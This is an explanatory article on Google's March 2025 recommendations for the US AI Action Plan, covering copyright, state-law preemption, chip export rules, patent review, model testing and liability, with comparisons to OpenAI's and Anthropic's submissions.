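# Google's 2025 submission to the White House on the US AI Action Plan

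## The White House request and the rules in dispute in early 2025

On 13 March 2025 Google sent the White House 12 pages of recommendations for the AI Action Plan, the national AI strategy that the Trump administration was then drafting. The submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation* (2025), drew attention because one of the world's largest AI developers was asking the government to keep copyrighted public material open to AI training and to override state laws on the most capable models. OpenAI filed a similar paper the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025).

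### From the executive order to the published comments

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order (Federal Register, 2025) commits the United States to sustaining its "global AI dominance" and gives the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan for doing so. Trump also told them to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend or rescind any that hindered this goal.

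The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public for ideas in a formal notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which appeared on 6 February. OSTP would accept comments of up to 15 pages on almost any AI topic, including chips, energy, intellectual property, regulation and export controls. Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text in the plan without attribution. OSTP said the plan should spare private companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", which, in its view, Biden's order had imposed.

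Vice President JD Vance made the same case in Paris five days later. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. The first page of Google's submission quotes his line from the speech about catching "lightning in a bottle".

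The comment period closed on 15 March. An early review by the law firm Mintz, *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*, gave the number of comments as 8,755. *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gave a similar number for 18 March. When OSTP published the comments on 24 April (NITRD, 2025), the White House (2025) announced "over 10,000". NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the comments, gives the exact figure as 10,068 on its official page, *Comments Received in Response to*. It reached that total after removing duplicates and off-topic messages, so the March counts must have been incomplete.

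Companies wrote only a small share of the submissions. IAPP's *AI in every home* counts about 755 from organisations and academics and more than 9,000 from individuals, nearly all of whom raised the risk that AI training infringes copyright. Google was therefore in a small minority on copyright by number of submissions, although OSTP was collecting ideas rather than holding a vote.

### What Google had at stake

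Google trains its own frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and rents out computing power and AI services around the world. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Proposes Requiring Reporting for Advanced AI, Cloud Providers* notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected the cloud business to bring in $50 billion in 2025. Writers and visual artists were suing Google in federal court in California over the works it had used to train its models. Copyright, state regulation and export controls therefore all affected its business directly. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found all three among the themes that recurred in the main submissions from industry and advocacy groups.

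### Copyright: fair use and data-mining exceptions

To train a generative model, a developer copies and stores text and images, many of them under copyright, and runs them through the model. US law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, so the developer needs either a licence or a legal defence. AI companies rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's permission.

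Congress never wrote a list of uses that are always fair. Section 107 of the Copyright Act instead gives judges four factors to weigh together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it puts the work to a new purpose
- the nature of the work (novels get more protection than factual writing)
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the market for the original

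A judge applies these to the facts of each case. The user normally raises fair use only after the copyright owner has sued, and has to prove it.

For AI training, some factors favour developers and others favour copyright owners. Developers copy whole works and do so for profit, both of which count against them. They reply that the model extracts patterns from the works and does not republish them. Google won on related reasoning in 2015, when a federal appeals court in New York held that it could scan millions of library books to make them searchable. But while a search index directs readers to the book, a chatbot or an image generator can produce material that competes with the works it was trained on, which bears on the fourth factor. Owners also argue that because AI companies can buy licences for training data, unpaid copying costs owners sales.

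No US court had ruled on generative AI training by March 2025. Mintz said numerous courts were still considering the question, and the US Copyright Office was preparing a report on it. The closest decision came a month earlier, when a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to train a search tool. The tool did not generate text, and the judge limited the ruling to non-generative AI.

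Some other countries have a text-and-data-mining exception, a statutory rule that lets people copy works for computer analysis under set conditions. Under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, may copy it for data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Research organisations mining for scientific purposes may do so despite a reservation. A developer in Europe can therefore check for a reservation before copying, while an American developer may not learn whether its copying was lawful until a court rules years later. Google praised fair use and data-mining exceptions in the same sentence, but American law includes fair use and has no data-mining exception, which only Congress could add.

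### State law: preemption and the 781 bills

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the supremacy clause in Article VI of the Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. A president cannot override a state statute by publishing a strategy, and a federal agency can displace one by regulation only where Congress has given it the power. No comprehensive federal AI statute existed in early 2025, so preempting state AI laws required a bill to pass both houses of Congress.

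In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts argues for preemption but explains why such a bill would be hard to draft. Congress would have to define "AI" without including ordinary software, and decide whether to override every state AI law or only those on training, testing and deploying frontier models. The narrower option would leave states free to regulate uses such as AI in job interviews, but Roberts concedes that even this line may be hard to draw. An organisation of state legislators argued against preemption in its own comment to OSTP. According to Mintz's summary, it said that the states had built up expertise that government otherwise lacked and that their laws could serve as models for Congress.

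OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced in the first weeks of 2025. That number framed the debate, but it overstates the pressure on AI developers. IAPP traces the figures in circulation to a tracker run by the consulting firm MultiState, and points out that not all of the bills put requirements on private companies. Most bills also never become law. Virginia's legislature, for example, passed a broad AI bill in February 2025, but the governor vetoed it in March.

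Some states, however, had enacted AI laws. Colorado adopted the first comprehensive one in May 2024, with duties for companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems. In California, 18 new AI laws took effect in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Colorado's law regulates systems based on their use, such as helping to decide who gets a job or a loan, rather than the capability of the underlying model, so preemption confined to frontier models would probably leave most of it intact.

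California's SB 1047 was the state bill that targeted frontier models, covering those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them for violations. Both chambers passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Roberts objects that it tied liability to ambiguous testing standards, and that California, as home to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, could in effect set AI policy for the whole country. After the veto, California's legislators could still write another bill.

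### Exports: how the AI Diffusion rule worked

The third dispute concerned a rule that the Biden administration issued in its final week. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on 15 January 2025. The rule covered advanced AI chips and the weights (learned numerical values) of the most powerful models whose developers keep the weights private. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Shortly before that date, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

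Earlier controls had focused on China and other countries of concern. The bureau now required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was. Commentators called the resulting groups tiers. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), names the top group as the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, for which officials would refuse licences by default. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and EU members such as Poland. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, compares them to train passengers in coach, well behind the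 front carriage.

Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. That measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts the cap to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Officials would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap to about 100,000 chips.

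Small purchases were exempt from both the licence and the cap. The threshold was 26.9 million units, or about 1,700 chips, which Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) prices at roughly $40 million. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a limit on chip orders, but the rule is stricter. It applies the limit to the total one final buyer receives from all sellers in a calendar year, so a buyer could not lawfully avoid it by splitting an order.

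Large cloud companies needed far more than 1,700 chips per country, so the Bureau of Industry and Security created a special status for them, the "Universal Validated End User". A company with this status needed only one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. Its chips did not count against the country caps, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). In return, the company accepted limits on where it put its computing power. The bureau measured compliance across the whole corporate group and counted every chip above the control threshold, so Google's in-house AI chips would count just as Nvidia's do.

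Suppose a US cloud company with this status owns the equivalent of one million high-end chips.

| Limit on a US-based company | Result for one million chips |
|---|---|
| At least 50% in the United States | 500,000 or more |
| At most 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies | 250,000 or fewer |
| At most 7% in any single country outside that group | 70,000 or fewer |

If the company is already at its ceiling of 70,000 chips in India and its customers there want 100,000 chips' worth of computing, it must own about 1.43 million chips worldwide to keep India's share within 7%. To add 30,000 chips in India, it therefore has to install nearly 400,000 elsewhere, whether or not it has customers for them, and at least half of the enlarged total has to be in the United States. A Chinese cloud company using Chinese chips would not be subject to these limits.

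The company also had to notify the bureau 180 days before the first shipment to a data centre in a new location, and to report its chips site by site twice a year. It needed permission to train the most powerful class of private model outside the allied countries, or to rent out computing power for that purpose to a company based outside them. Customers everywhere could still use finished models.

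Whether all this put US cloud companies at a disadvantage, as Google argued, depends on the comparison. They clearly had less freedom than under the earlier rules, which had left much of the middle group alone, but they did rather well compared with others subject to the same rule. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* identifies the large US cloud companies as the main holders of the trusted status, and the company in the example could put 70,000 chips in India, while all the buyers there without such status had to share a cap of about 50,000. Google's complaint is strongest on the 50% requirement, because only American companies had to keep half of their computing power at home. A Japanese or French company with the same status still had to respect the 25% and 7% limits.

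## What Google asked for on 13 March 2025

Google sorted its requests into three parts: investment in AI, the government's own use of AI, and policy towards other countries. It also published a short blog post that day, which Investing.com's *Google suggests policy reforms to secure U.S. as AI powerhouse* (2025) attributes to Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. The post follows the same three headings but does not contain the word "copyright". It refers instead to preserving "access to data for fair learning", a phrase that Google also used in the submission without defining it.

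Google opened the part on investment by complaining that AI policymaking had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does to innovation, competitiveness and scientific leadership. It gave no evidence for this. In June 2024, Google's *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024) had called the US government's approach thoughtful and credited Biden's executive order, since revoked, with giving regulators detailed guidance. Several of the 2025 requests were already in that post, so Google's tone had changed more than its policy, probably to suit the new administration.

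### Export controls and state law

Google supported the security goals behind the Diffusion rule on exports, but warned that the rule "may undermine" the administration's economic aims by putting disproportionate burdens on US cloud providers. It did not ask for repeal. It promised a detailed analysis by 15 May, the deadline for comments on the rule. The submission did not name the provisions Google objected to, so the White House could not tell from it whether the company's main problem was keeping half of its computing power in the United States, the 7% ceiling per country or the paperwork.

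Google also asked for quicker export licensing and for the Bureau of Industry and Security to have more resources and better tools, including AI systems for monitoring supply chains and catching smugglers. Both requests suit a large company that applies for licences openly, since tougher enforcement would fall mostly on smugglers and the resellers who supply them.

Google worded its request on state law in three ways that differ in scope. In its opening summary, it asked the federal government to preempt state laws "on frontier AI development". The heading of the detailed request refers to state AI laws in general, "especially" those on frontier development. The request itself covers state laws "that affect frontier AI models", and "affect" could be read broadly. The narrowest version would not preempt Colorado's law on high-risk systems. But if a lender builds its system on Gemini, Google's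 own frontier model, that law arguably affects a frontier model. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) left out the frontier limit and reported a call to preempt state-level AI laws.

Google argued that frontier AI is a federal matter because it affects national security, and that differing state rules would slow development. It also asked for a national approach to privacy, saying that companies cannot be sure how to comply with many state privacy laws at once.

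Instead of state rules, Google wanted the government to regulate applications of AI in proportion to their risk, building on each sector's existing rules. It pointed out that autocorrect does not pose the same risks as a healthcare system in an emergency room. Walker had said more bluntly in 2024 that what is illegal without AI is illegal with it, and that the country has no "Department of Engines". Google also preferred technical standards to legislative thresholds, like the training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047, because standards keep up better with the technology.

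Relying on existing sector regulators could work reasonably well for a medical device or a loan. But no sector regulator covers the training of a frontier model, and Google proposed no binding federal rule for it. If Congress had done exactly what Google asked, California could not have enforced a successor to SB 1047, and the federal replacement would have been voluntary tests and standards.

### Copyright and privacy

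Google's argument on copyright takes up one paragraph and goes as follows:

1. Fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions "have been critical" in letting AI systems learn from earlier knowledge and publicly available data.
2. They let developers train on copyrighted, publicly available material "without significantly impacting rightsholders".
3. They spare developers negotiations with data holders that are often "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy".

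"Publicly available" material can still be under copyright. For example, a newspaper still owns an article that anyone can open online.

Google's argument depends mostly on its claim that training does rightsholders little harm, for which it cited nothing. That claim concerns market harm, the fourth fair-use factor, which courts were still considering. Google's claim about negotiations is easier to accept, but negotiating is also how owners get paid. Its one example was a tool that searches scientific papers for insights and new hypotheses. This example is easy to defend because such a tool does little to replace the papers.

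Google had argued the point at greater length in February 2025, in its response to a UK government consultation on AI and copyright. It wrote that a model learns from billions of data points, so no single work is necessary and nobody can set a sensible price for one. It concluded that training on the open web "must be free", meaning that owners may refuse to let developers use their work but have no right to payment. This does not really follow. If each work adds almost nothing, that is a reason to pay each owner very little rather than nothing, and Google also held that the collection as a whole makes the data useful. Its practical objection is stronger, since developers often cannot find out who owns the material they collect from the web. Google also acknowledged that it had signed agreements with some rightsholders, for instance for data access and digitisation.

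Google's submission names no statute for Congress to amend, no executive order for Trump to sign and no new exemption, so an administration that agreed with Google on copyright had no obvious next step. In the UK, by contrast, Google backed a copyright exception for data mining for any purpose, unless the owner opts out, and a further exception for commercial research. It probably asked for nothing similar in the US because it thought the law there was already on its side. Google told the British that their law was unclear on training, but asking Congress for an exception while fighting its own lawsuits might have suggested that fair use was not enough.

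Google's submission also omitted an opt-out for website owners. In his 2024 principles, Walker had supported both fair use and letting website owners keep their content out of AI training by machine-readable means. Google has offered a control for this, Google-Extended, since September 2023. Site owners set it in robots.txt, the file where they list what automated crawlers may not collect. Nothing suggests that Google meant to withdraw the tool, but without an opt-out the submission offered rightsholders nothing in return.

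On privacy, Google wanted a federal law that treats "publicly available" and "anonymous" data differently from data that identifies a person. A forum post under someone's real name is both public and identifying, and Google's proposed exemption for public information would presumably let developers train on it without asking the writer.

### Patent review

Google's third request about access to data concerned patents. Inter partes review lets anyone except a patent's owner ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel the patent on the ground that the invention was old or obvious. The office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board hears the case, usually faster and more cheaply than a court would. The challenger first has to show a reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers). Even then the office may refuse to start a review, and Google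 objected to these discretionary refusals. It singled out *Fintiv*, a 2020 case in which the board set out when it would refuse a review because a court was already hearing a dispute over the same patent.

Google said that early computers, and then the internet, had brought a flood of patents on ordinary functions performed "on a computer" or "via the internet". It expected the same with AI, and warned that foreign owners could use bad patents to hold up American companies. It noted that the number of US patents going to China had grown by more than 30% in a year. The same procedure would also protect Google from American patent owners.

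To show how often the patent office makes mistakes, Google cited a study and wrote that the error rate "may be nearly 40%" for software-related technologies. *Where's the Innovation* (Miller, 2013) used 980 patents on which courts had ruled in cases filed between 2000 and 2010 to estimate how patents in general would do in court, with a statistical model to correct for the fact that litigated patents are unusual. It estimated that courts would find 39% of software patents at least partly invalid, against 28% of all patents. A patent with twenty claims counts as partly invalid if a court strikes out just one. The study supports Google's view that software patents are weaker than average, but it did not measure the office's errors directly or show that the office should have rejected nearly 40% of software patents outright. Its data are also much older than the AI patents that worried Google.

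The administration then moved in the opposite direction. The board agreed to hear 68% of requests in fiscal 2024 and 42% partway through fiscal 2026, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*. The office also proposed a rule that would turn the *Fintiv* factor on parallel lawsuits into an automatic bar to review, Fish & Richardson's *USPTO’s Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review* reports. Google fought the refusals in court and lost. In February 2026, a federal appeals court held that the office could issue its instructions on refusals without first taking public comment, according to National Law Review's *USPTO Director IPR Institution Discretion Survives APA Challenge* (2026). In their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Intel and Google asked the Supreme Court to let judges review such rules, and objected that the office had claimed "unlimited discretion"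 for its director. The court declined to hear them on 7 December, BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Intel, Google challenge to U.S. agency’s patent-review policy* (2026) reports. In October, it had turned down another Google appeal, over the office's practice of protecting patents that have been in force for years, according to Brachmann's *SCOTUS Heeds SG’s Call to Deny Google’s Challenge of PTAB Settled Expectations* (2026).

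### Energy, research, skills and government purchasing

Google called a possible lack of new energy the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term, and asked for faster permits and more transmission lines. It cited projections that AI data centres would need nearly 40 gigawatts more in 2026 than in 2024. Its source, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), gives about 40 gigawatts as AI's total consumption by 2026, so the increase would be smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling. For research, Google wanted more computing power for scientists, partnerships with the national laboratories and the release of government datasets, which it noted could help commercial training. It also asked for technical education from school onwards and easier immigration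 for AI experts. In the part on government adoption, the only one where it asked the government to "mandate" anything, Google wanted quicker security approvals, cloud systems from several vendors that work together, and action against anticompetitive licensing and bundling. It named no rival, but it sold less cloud computing than Amazon or Microsoft, so rules that make it easier for agencies to switch providers or split contracts would help it win business.

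### Testing frontier models at home and abroad

Google did not deny that frontier models carry risks. In the international part, Google wrote that rapid advances, including progress towards artificial general intelligence, called for new federal efforts on national security. It wanted the government to be able to evaluate models itself in fields where it has unique expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google proposed four tasks for the Commerce Department and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

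- Create voluntary technical evaluations for major risks. One might test whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.
- Write guidelines for security and for "responsible scaling", the practice of adding safeguards as a model's capabilities pass set levels.
- Develop safety benchmarks and protections such as tamper-proofing, which makes it harder to strip the safeguards out of a model.
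- Help a private industry of AI evaluators to grow.

Google used the word "voluntary" only for the evaluations, but it did not ask for the other tasks to be legally binding either. It also did not say what should happen when a model does badly in a test, such as whether the developer would have to delay the release.

Google then proposed extending this approach abroad through "home government" testing, under the slogan "test once, run everywhere". For example, if Google built a model that might help with cyberattacks, US government experts would test it for that risk with Google's cooperation. If Japan had a reciprocity arrangement with the United States, it would accept the result and let Google sell the model there without a Japanese government test.

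The idea has merit, because repeating the same test in thirty countries would cost a lot and add little, and some tests depend on classified knowledge that few governments have. But Japan would be relying on a government that wants American AI companies to succeed, which was the declared purpose of the action plan. Google also proposed a low standard, since developers would have to "demonstrate collaboration" with their home government on the assessments but not necessarily pass them. And although the assessments would be "narrowly targeted" at national security, Google wanted market access "without the need for additional government evaluations". Read literally, that could stop Japan from testing for problems the US government had never looked at, such as errors in Japanese medical advice.

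Google later kept the idea but changed who would do the testing. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), it proposed that other countries automatically accept models verified by an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.

Besides reciprocity with other governments, Google asked the administration to deter them from restricting AI, through commercial diplomacy and digital trade rules in future trade agreements. It wrote that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models.

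### Liability and disclosure

Google said that if governments decide to put specific legal duties on high-risk AI systems, whoever has the most control over a step in a system's life should be liable for that step. It did not ask for a new liability law.

Under Google's proposal, if a bank turned a developer's general-purpose model into an assistant for its customers, the developer would be responsible for faults in the training, which it controls, and for giving the bank proper documentation. The bank would decide what the assistant may do and how closely staff monitor it. If the assistant misstated loan terms because the bank never tested it on loans, the bank would be liable. If a customer got the assistant to write convincing fake messages from the bank and used them to steal from other people, the customer would be responsible for the fraud, and the bank perhaps for poor monitoring.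 The developer would owe the victims nothing, because Google held that developers should not answer for "misuse by customers or end users".

The case is difficult if the fraud worked because the model's safeguards were weak. The developer should be responsible under the control rule, because it built the safeguards, but not under the exclusion for misuse. Google did not say which rule takes precedence. It argued that a developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses its model. This is true when the bank downloads the model and runs it itself. It is less true when the developer runs the model on its own servers, as Google does for its cloud customers, because the developer can then set terms of use and cut off an abuser.

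Existing law did not settle such cases. Public comments showed a need for more clarity on how current law applies to developers, deployers and users, according to *Liability Rules and Standards* by NTIA, the Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications and internet policy.

Google wanted developers to give deployers the information they need, such as how the developer trained a model and how people can oversee it. For everyone else, it favoured technical reports and model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's uses, tests and limits. Both were already common in the industry, and the developer largely decides what goes into them. Google asked the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy a product or show attackers how to get round a model's protections. It said the EU was considering overly broad requirements.

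The objection about attackers is plausible for details of a model's safeguards but weaker for a list of training sources, which many copyright owners want. Google also opposed such a list in its UK response, arguing that developers cannot document the status of every work because copyright has no complete register, and that courts can already order disclosure in individual cases. But owners have to suspect that a developer used their work before they go to court, and without some disclosure many would have no way of knowing.

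Google supported labels and watermarks, including its own SynthID system, for AI-generated images, audio and video. It wanted their use to spread through shared industry standards, and conceded that determined people can remove them.

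## How the submission compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and how it was received

Two of Google's main competitors also published their advice on the Action Plan. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, sent 10 pages on 6 March, and OpenAI (2025) sent 15 on 13 March, the same day as Google. All three companies wanted faster approval of power lines and more use of AI in government, but they differed on four other subjects.

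| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Keep fair use and data-mining exceptions | Keep fair use, for the sake of national security | No request |
| State law | Override state laws that affect frontier models | Shield companies that join a voluntary federal programme | No request |
| Chip exports | Avoid disproportionate burdens on US cloud companies | Keep the three tiers but move more countries into the top one | Tighten the limits |
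| Testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if evidence shows critical risks |

The companies probably wrote with the new administration in mind, so their papers may not fully reflect their views, as the Center for AI Safety warned in *AI Action Plan Responses*. OpenAI's submission was the most combative. Its first page described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States by 2030, while Google mentioned China only when discussing patents. Anthropic based its case on a forecast that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

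### Copyright

OpenAI and Google both wanted to keep training on copyrighted material under fair use, but OpenAI made this a question of national security. It argued that Chinese developers will use whatever data they like, and that if American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google also wrote about global competition in AI but did not connect it to copyright, as Axios pointed out in *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025).

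OpenAI was probably right that copyright would do little to hold back Chinese developers, but its conclusion doesn't follow. OpenAI wrote earlier in the same paper that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, a developer that lost half its data would suffer a limited setback and could make up some of the loss with more computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same objection in *OpenAI #11* and called OpenAI's claim "patently absurd". The loss would be more serious if the missing works were much better than the rest.

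OpenAI also asked more of the government than Google did. It wanted officials to follow the copyright lawsuits and weigh in where important principles were at stake, and to keep other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American companies. It objected to the EU's opt-out for copyright owners, and to a similar British plan, because opt-outs make the supply of data less predictable. Google could hardly have made the same objection, since it had backed an exception with an opt-out in the UK a month earlier.

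Neither company asked for a new statute, although OpenAI complained that no US statute clearly protects AI training. Meta went further and asked Trump for an executive order declaring that training is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

Anthropic's submission did not mention copyright, but Anthropic belonged to a coalition with Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that submitted a comment on copyright on 14 March. AI Progress (2025) asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use, and to prohibit governments from forcing companies to disclose their datasets. It also opposed a statutory licence, under which the law would let developers use works in return for a set payment. It argued that such a scheme would have to handle royalties for billions of works, including anonymous and unclaimed ones.

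Google thus asked for more through the coalition than under its own name. Members may not agree with every line of a joint comment, but copyright was the coalition's main subject, so Anthropic's membership is better evidence of its position on copyright than its silence is.

### State law

OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement in which companies would keep the Commerce Department informed about the risks and capabilities of their models, and could test them on the secure premises of federal agencies. In return, they would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to government contracts and "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules, and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

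Google asked for preemption of state law without conditions, whereas OpenAI's plan would exempt only developers that cooperated with Washington.

OpenAI was no clearer than Google about which state laws it wanted relief from. It first referred to all 781 state bills, then to rules on frontier security. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was seeking exemption from all liability. OpenAI did not explicitly ask for this, but it never said what the other "liability protections" would be.

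Anthropic mentioned the states only to suggest that the federal government work with them on permits for power plants and data centres. It did not discuss preemption, even when it asked the government to encourage companies towards a common standard for disclosing how they test and secure their models. It gave no reason, but preemption without federal rules would have fitted badly with its view that tests might have to become compulsory.

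Opinion outside the companies was divided. In TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, the Forrester analyst Alla Valente warned that businesses could face 50 very different sets of rules. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the lack of a unified approach "ineffective and duplicative". Jason Corso, a computer scientist and co-founder of an AI startup, was more worried about a federal framework that left out safety, because decisions about safety would then fall to the companies that use AI.

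In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel (2025) took the opposite side. Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, said that when companies complain of a "fragmented regulatory environment", they mean that states might act. This criticism fits Google, which used that phrase and proposed no binding federal rule for frontier developers. It doesn't fit Anthropic's submission, although Brakel named Anthropic among the companies whose lobbying he criticised.

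### Chip exports

OpenAI proposed keeping the Diffusion rule's three tiers but changing which countries belonged in them. Countries that committed to using AI democratically could join the top tier, and the middle tier would include only countries that had let chips leak to China or its allies. OpenAI also proposed removing the caps on how much computing power a country could buy. Google would have gained from these changes because the 25% and 7% limits on US cloud companies would have applied to far fewer countries. Google would still have had to keep half of its computing power in the United States.

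Microsoft, a larger cloud company than Google, also wanted more countries in the top tier, as Meyer (2025) reports in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Microsoft supported the requirement that advanced chips go only to data centres the US government has certified as secure, and asked for more resources to enforce it. Google could have been just as specific about the changes it wanted.

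Anthropic wanted tighter controls:

- It asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China within the existing limits. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Developers now need a lot of generated text for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and learns from the successful ones.
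- It wanted to lower the threshold of about 1,700 chips below which buyers in the middle tier needed no licence, because smugglers could exploit it.
- Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies.

Commercial interests probably explain part of this disagreement. Google had cloud customers around the world, whereas Anthropic mainly sold access to its models, so limits on chip exports hurt its business less. Google was also an investor in Anthropic, with a 14% stake according to a New York Times report cited by the Center for AI Safety, but the two companies still disagreed. Anthropic had another reason to support limits, because it expected very powerful AI soon, which would make delaying China by even a year or two matter much more. The companies did agree that the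 Bureau of Industry and Security needed more resources.

### Testing

Only Anthropic accepted that testing might become mandatory. It wrote that the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence that AI systems pose them, and that the government must first be able to gather that evidence. It therefore asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that worked with developers on testing their models.

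Anthropic supported this with its own results. It had found that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was getting better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. It had also found that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious.

OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single point of contact for companies, on a "purely voluntary" basis. Google proposed that the Commerce Department and NIST do the work, and did not mention the institute. The omission may have been deliberate, since mass firings had hit both the institute and NIST hard, as Meyer notes.

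The three submissions were closer in practice than this suggests. The tests Anthropic proposed would also have been voluntary at first, and it did not say how much evidence would justify making them compulsory. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's proposals as a "least you can do" agenda that pushed the largest risks aside, though with many thoughtful details.

### Misuse and safety

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, attacked Google's position that developers should not be held responsible for misuse by customers or end users. If someone used a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen, Newton wrote, Google would not want to be responsible, apparently because it had not known what the person was going to do. Newton disclosed in the column that his partner worked at Anthropic.

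Google's reason was that deployers can often see and monitor how people use a model better than developers can. But this does not apply when people use Gemini through Google's own app, where Google is both developer and deployer. Google also wanted the government to test frontier models for biological risks, so it knew that someone might try what Newton described, even if it could not know who. A law could account for this by making developers liable only if they had failed to take reasonable precautions, but Google's wording would rule out even that.

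Newton also reported that Google's and OpenAI's submissions each use the word "safety" just once. This is right for Google's, which refers to "safety benchmarks", but OpenAI's uses the word at least three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a sentence about international standards and regulation. The Center for AI Safety made a similar mistake when it wrote that OpenAI had avoided the term "AI safety" entirely. The corrected count hardly affects their point, because none of these three uses is about what OpenAI's own models might do. Anthropic also mostly avoided the word, and wrote about the same dangers as matters of national security.

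Google's case for relying on technical reports and model cards soon looked weaker. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models available, but did not publish a technical report on it until weeks later. Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you* describes that report as sparse, with almost no information relevant to safety. Because publishing such reports was voluntary, Google was free to publish late and leave out what outsiders most wanted to know.

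### The entertainers' letter

Most of the public reaction was about copyright. Just before the 15 March deadline, more than 400 actors, musicians, directors and other entertainers, including Cate Blanchett, Paul McCartney and Guillermo del Toro, sent the White House a joint letter, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*. They wrote that their industry supports over 2.3 million American jobs and pays over $229 billion in wages a year. They accused Google and OpenAI of "arguing for a special government exemption" that would let the companies exploit creative work freely, and asked the administration to uphold existing copyright law.

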